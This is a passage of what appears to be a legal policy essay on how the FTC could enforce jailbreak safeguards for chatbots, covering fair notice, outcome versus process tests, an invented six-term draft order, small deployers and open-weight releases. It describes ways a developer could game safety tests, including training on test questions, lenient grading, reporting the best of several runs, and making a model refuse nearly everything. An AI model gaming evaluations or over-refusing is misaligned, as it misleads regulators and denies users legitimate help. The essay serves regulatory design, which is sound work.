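An AI developer will also argue that it was never told that the law required better safeguards. The Third Circuit rejected a similar argument in *F.T.C. v. Wyndham Worldwide Corp.* (2015), holding that a company has enough notice if it can reasonably foresee that a court might find its conduct unlawful. The court applied this lenient standard because Section 5 is a civil law, businesses can be expected to check the law before they act, and the case involved no constitutional rights.

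The last reason may not apply to a chatbot. If a safeguard rule restricts what a model may tell people, the developer can argue that the rule raises a First Amendment issue and that developers deserve more precise notice than a hotel chain does.

AI developers have also had less notice than Wyndham had. Before hackers first attacked Wyndham, the FTC had published a guidebook advising businesses to use firewalls, strong passwords and encryption, and had issued four or five complaints about poor security. The guidebook did not state that the law required any particular measure, but the Third Circuit thought it could have helped Wyndham see the risk. AI developers have the Nomad complaint and the FTC staff's 2023 advice to build in durable protections, but no FTC complaint about an easily jailbroken model.

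Developers have much clearer notice of some duties than of others. DFRLab (2024), a research group at the Atlantic Council, reviewed the FTC's cybersecurity cases and concluded that the agency had in effect built up a body of "reasonable" practices. The failings it found included not monitoring reports of technical vulnerabilities, and the National Law Review notes that the FTC also accused Nomad of having no process for handling them. A developer that ignored a researcher's email reporting a vulnerability would therefore struggle to argue that it lacked notice. But if the FTC objected that a model's attack success rate was 12 percent when it should have been 6 percent, the developer would have a strong argument that it had no notice of that standard.

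The FTC has continued to conclude security cases under its current leadership. On June 5, 2026, it gave final approval to a modified order against Illuminate, according to the National Law Review's *When “We Take Security Seriously” Isn’t Enough* (2026). But it has cancelled the Rytr order, and a senior official has criticised cases based on what someone might do with a technology. An older decision cited in Wyndham warned that the law must not lull people "into a false sense of security", and a developer could argue that the FTC did this. The argument should fail for the company with the one-message jailbreak. The commissioners objected in Rytr to the lack of proven harm, whereas here the banks have identified victims.

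Wyndham also never seriously argued that its security passed the cost-benefit test. An AI company could support that argument by keeping a dated record of the safeguards it considered, the over-refusals it measured and its reasons for rejecting any of those safeguards. If the company's estimates were honest, the record would be good evidence of care even if they later proved wrong. A company that had never measured its over-refusals would struggle to convince a judge that they were its reason for leaving out a filter.

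### Outcome tests and process tests

A regulator could judge safeguards by their results or by the company's procedures. A standard based on results might set a maximum attack success rate, such as 5 percent of forbidden requests. A standard based on procedures might require the company to test each model before release, monitor for misuse, run a channel for reports and fix reported jailbreaks within a set time.

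An outcome test measures what the public cares about and leaves engineers free to choose their methods. But a company can game it at almost every step. It can train the model on the test questions, choose old attacks that no longer work well, or use a lenient grader that counts a vague but dangerous answer as a refusal. It can test its consumer app and sell the same model to other businesses without the app's filters. It can also make the model refuse nearly everything, which gives a very low attack success rate but makes the product useless.

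A company can cheat on a safeguard test by secretly running it several times and reporting only the best result. Suppose the test has 100 requests, the model may fail at most 5 percent of them, and its true failure rate is 8 percent. If each request is independent, the model will pass a single run about 18 percent of the time. With five runs, the company will get at least one passing result about 63 percent of the time. The regulator can prevent this by having an outsider run a larger test once, with requests the company has not seen.

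Process tests are easier to check from records, and they don't depend on whether the attacks in the test resemble next year's attacks. But companies can game them too. A company could hire testers with little skill for one afternoon. It could meet a seven-day repair deadline by blocking the exact wording of a jailbreak while ignoring obvious variations, or close most reports as duplicates. It could collect alerts about suspicious accounts without any employee reading them. According to the Raine family's complaint, OpenAI's software flagged hundreds of their son's messages, so monitoring alone does not guarantee that anyone will step in.

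A mixture of process rules and outcome tests would be harder to game. The rules could require the company to respond to jailbreaks, and a few small tests could check whether the response worked. A limit on over-refusals, or at least a duty to report them, would discourage the company from passing the tests by refusing everything.

### A draft order

The following six terms are invented. They apply to a scenario in which the FTC has won a case against the company whose model could be jailbroken with one message, and an independent assessor checks compliance.

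1. The company must not release a new model in its app until it has tested the model against every listed jailbreak, with 200 requests that its own rules forbid, and has reported how many of 1,000 legitimate requests the model refuses. The list contains every one-message jailbreak that the company has received, or that the assessor has found on a public website, at least 30 days before release.
2. The company must not release the model if any listed jailbreak gets it to fulfil more than 10 of the 200 forbidden requests.
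3. The company must publish an address for jailbreak reports, and within five working days it must tell each sender whether it could reproduce the jailbreak.
4. Within 30 days of reproducing a one-message jailbreak, the company must block it and at least nine of ten rewordings that the assessor writes.
5. Every day the company must search for accounts that have used a listed jailbreak more than 20 times, and an employee must review each account within two working days.
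6. The company must be able to switch off any feature of its app within an hour, and must test this every three months.

| Term | What experts could still dispute | How it could age |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Whether a small update makes a "new model" | Attackers may move to long conversations or images |
| Limit of 10 in 200 | Whether a vague answer fulfils a request | Better defences may make it too lenient, or a new attack may make it impossible |
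| Replies to reports | Very little | Automated reports may flood the address |
| Repair within 30 days | Whether a rewording is a fair one | Scammers may adopt new jailbreaks within hours |
| Account searches | Whether an altered jailbreak is still the listed one | Scammers may spread their requests over many accounts |
| Off switch | What counts as a feature | Very little |

The draft order has to avoid the vagueness that defeated the FTC's order in *LabMD v. Fed. Trade Commission* (2018). The Eleventh Circuit noted that a judge needs clear and convincing evidence to hold a company in contempt of an injunction. The draft's deadlines meet that standard best, because a judge can check them against dated emails and logs. The limit of 10 in 200 is precise only if the order also specifies who grades the answers and how. Examples of an answer that just counts toward the limit and one that just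 falls short would help.

The FTC already includes some terms like these in its orders. Its order against DealerBuilt, which sells software to car dealers, requires the company to test its network for vulnerabilities every four months and try to break into it at least once a year, according to the FTC. The order against Nomad's owner requires "a way to quickly pause or limit the functioning of" its product, as Inside Privacy reports. DealerBuilt therefore knows it must run tests, and Nomad's owner knows it must have a way to pause or limit its product, though both orders also include more general duties.

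Precision matters because penalties can grow quickly. At the current maximum of $53,088 a day, a company that fixed a single jailbreak 100 days late could owe up to $5.3 million. *LabMD v. Fed. Trade Commission* links the need for clarity to such penalties.

A judge who followed the Eleventh Circuit might still find six terms too many. If the FTC proved only that the company ignored a known jailbreak, the repair deadline would be easy to justify, but the off switch would be harder. In a settlement, however, the company can agree to all six.

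The draft would need updating long before a ten- or twenty-year order expired. The list of jailbreaks stays current without amendment, but a rule about one-message jailbreaks doesn't cover a method that takes six messages. Section 5, as published by govinfo, lets the FTC reopen an order when the facts or the law have changed, or when the public interest requires it, after giving the company notice and a chance to be heard. A company can also request a change, and if it makes a satisfactory case for reopening, the FTC must decide within 120 days of the request. That is quick for a legal process, but a company could release another model in that time. Specific terms are easier to enforce than general ones but go out of date sooner, so the FTC would have to review such an order regularly, perhaps every two years.

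### Small deployers

The same cost-benefit test applies to the many businesses that sell chatbots built on another company's model, but the figures are very different. Suppose a tutoring company has 2,000 students. Building its own filter would cost $300,000 a year and prevent $15,000 in expected harm, so it would be unreasonable to demand one. Switching on the model supplier's filter and writing careful instructions for the model would cost $3,000 and prevent $10,000 in expected harm, so the company should do both.

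A small deployer usually can't retrain the model or see how its safeguards work, so reasonable care would mean choosing a supplier with decent safeguards, keeping them on, limiting what the chatbot can do, and passing jailbreak reports on to the supplier. A business that markets its chatbot to children should do more, because the expected harm is greater. Being small would not excuse a business for leaving out a free safeguard.

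A deployer that trains the model further takes on more responsibility. Musser and colleagues noted that when organisations adapt a central model, a defence that works on one version may not work on another. The supplier's test results would be poor evidence about the altered chatbot, so the deployer would have to test it again. A draft order for such a company might keep the reporting address and the testing but leave out the assessor, whose fee could exceed the harm prevented.

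### Open-weight releases

For an open-weight model, the most important decision is whether to publish it. Four of the draft order's six terms would have little effect on copies already downloaded. A low attack success rate before release would not mean much either, because users can remove the refusal training.

A more useful test would measure what the model can do after someone has removed its safeguards. The developer would then compare the extra harm from publishing the model with the benefits, which include research, competition and the privacy of running a model on one's own computer. Publication may add almost no harm if people can already download an equally capable model, but it could do a great deal of irreversible harm if the new model is the first that can help an amateur with a dangerous task.

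The FTC would have difficulty bringing such a case. It would be asking a judge to call publishing the weights itself unfair, often before anyone had been harmed, and it would have to weigh the lost benefits of publication against its case. A more modest demand would be staged release, in which the developer first offers the model through its own website, where it can filter requests and observe misuse, and publishes the weights some months later.

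A company that runs someone else's open-weight model on its own servers can still add safeguards, so a court could hold it to the same standard as any other chatbot company of its size.
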